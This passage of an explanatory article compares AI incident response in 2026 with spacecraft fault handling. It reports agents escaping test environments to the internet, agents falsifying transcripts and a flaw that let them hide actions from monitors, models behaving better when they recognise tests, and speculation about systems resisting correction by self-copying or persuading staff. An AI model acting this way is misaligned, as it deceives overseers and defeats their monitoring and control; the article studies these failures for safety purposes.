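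The total number of incidents is in dispute. California sued OpenAI on 16 November and alleges at least 80, but no court has tested the allegations. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI replied that every major AI company has this problem and that the company has investigated openly.

Some incidents had simpler causes. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed hacking incidents that occurred during tests the security company Irregular ran for them. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, says his staff caused the incidents by setting up the isolation incorrectly, and that they fixed the mistake the same day (Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*). He has published few technical details, but the explanation is plausible, and NASA also attributes most spacecraft failures to human faults.

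### Fifteen minutes, then two and a half hours

OpenAI responded much faster on 20 September 2026, when a model in training reached the internet because of a configuration error. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September.

A response within three hours could have cut short the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted more than two days, but it would be too slow to prevent harm that an agent can do in an hour. Most of the delay now comes after the alert, so quicker detection would save little time. JPL's rule for automating fault responses would favour stopping a suspect training run automatically and investigating afterwards, because a false alarm would waste only some computing time, a small loss compared with an interrupted orbit insertion.

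OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and had teams of agents try to escape from its test environments. The agents found routes to the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). These tests resemble engineers injecting faults into a ground copy of a spacecraft.

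METR and Redwood said on 22 October that an earlier review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

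### Telemetry that may mislead

Developers learn much of what they know about a model's intentions from its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI used chains of thought to trace the July incident back to training, where it found that cheating had become more common over time and had sometimes earned a reward. But a chain of thought helps detect faults only if it is readable and reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor.

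The records can also be wrong. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale. When Voyager 1 sent false readings in 2022, the strength of its radio signal gave engineers an independent check. For AI systems, the equivalent is a log that the model cannot alter.

Even accurate records can mislead if a model recognises when it is being tested, as Kokotajlo fears. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, reported on training meant to stop models from acting covertly, for example by withholding information that matters to the task. In tests, the training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's model o3 from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. However, the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested and behaved better when they did, so the researchers could not rule out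 that this explained part of the improvement.

As an invented example, suppose a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, but does so in 10 percent of other cases.

| | Tests the model recognises | Covert actions measured | Covert actions when it suspects no test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| After training | 95% | 0.5% | 10% |

The measured rate falls tenfold although the model is no safer in real use. The actual training may well have done much better than this, but researchers cannot tell from the measured rate alone. They would also need to know how often the model recognised the tests, which its output does not always show.

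### Hosted models, published weights and probes

Engineers have far better access to a hosted model than to any probe.

| Condition | Distant probe | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | Limited telemetry, mostly well understood | Detailed records, which can be hard to interpret | The developer sees little of how others use the model |
| There is time | Signals may take hours, but many faults develop slowly | Commands arrive almost at once, but the model can also act quickly | A faulty copy may run for years |
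| The path works | One radio link, sometimes with a backup | Direct control of the computers | None from the developer to other people's copies |
| A remedy exists | Patches and whatever spares are on board | Shutdown, an earlier version or retraining | A corrected version that people may choose not to install |

Unlike JPL with Voyager 1's computer, OpenAI can make exact copies of a hosted model, run them in thousands of situations and discard them. It can also change a copy without risking the original. Stopping a model can be difficult, because a large company may be running many versions for different teams. After OpenAI identified its agents' role, it took nine days to find the last version from that model family.

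Reading a model's memory is also less informative than reading a spacecraft's. Engineers could find the damaged words in Voyager 1's memory readout because they knew what the program should look like. Developers can read every weight in a model, but for most weights nobody knows what the correct value would be. They therefore repair behaviour by retraining, which changes many weights at once and can have side effects. For instance, Chen and colleagues note that training a model to be more consistent can strengthen bad tendencies it already has. That is why their agents had to work on all ten failures together in the experiment with Opus 4.8.

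A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up the most useful of these advantages. After the GPT-4o rollback, a commentator quoted by the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that nobody could have rolled back an open model. Users can still repair or delete their own copies, so the model is not beyond repair as Viking 1 was. But the developer cannot force them to, and anyone who prefers the faulty version can keep it. Theft of a hosted model's weights would have the same effect, so the developer's ability to repair the model depends on keeping its weights secure.

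Outsiders can find faults and study remedies more easily in models with published weights. Chen and colleagues ran most of their experiments on such models.

### Systems that might resist correction

No model in these cases prevented its developer from shutting it down. The July agents falsified some records and found new routes after OpenAI had closed the old ones, but OpenAI could still stop the tests and lock away the weights. A far more capable system might try to avoid correction by hiding its faults, copying itself to computers elsewhere or persuading staff to leave it running, which could undermine several of the four conditions at once. Spacecraft faults do not resist correction on purpose, and the AI incidents so far do not show how well present safeguards would work against such a system.

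The repair study offers only a little more help. Claude Sonnet 5 scores 156 on an index that combines many tests of ability, and the model it helped align scores 158. Small steps like this might add up if each generation can help align a slightly better one, but one step does not show that the next will work. The study also does not measure how much of what people learn from weaker systems will apply to much stronger ones.

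The known cases are a biased sample too, because they include only faults that somebody eventually noticed. If a model concealed its actions well, it would be missing from the sample. OpenAI discovered many of its incidents by going back through old records after July.

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a warning shot. One of the investigators agrees in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal piece in Planned Obsolescence, and thinks it might be the last one. If it is, developers will have to find the next serious fault through their own tests and monitoring, which for about eight weeks either missed this one or led them to misread it.
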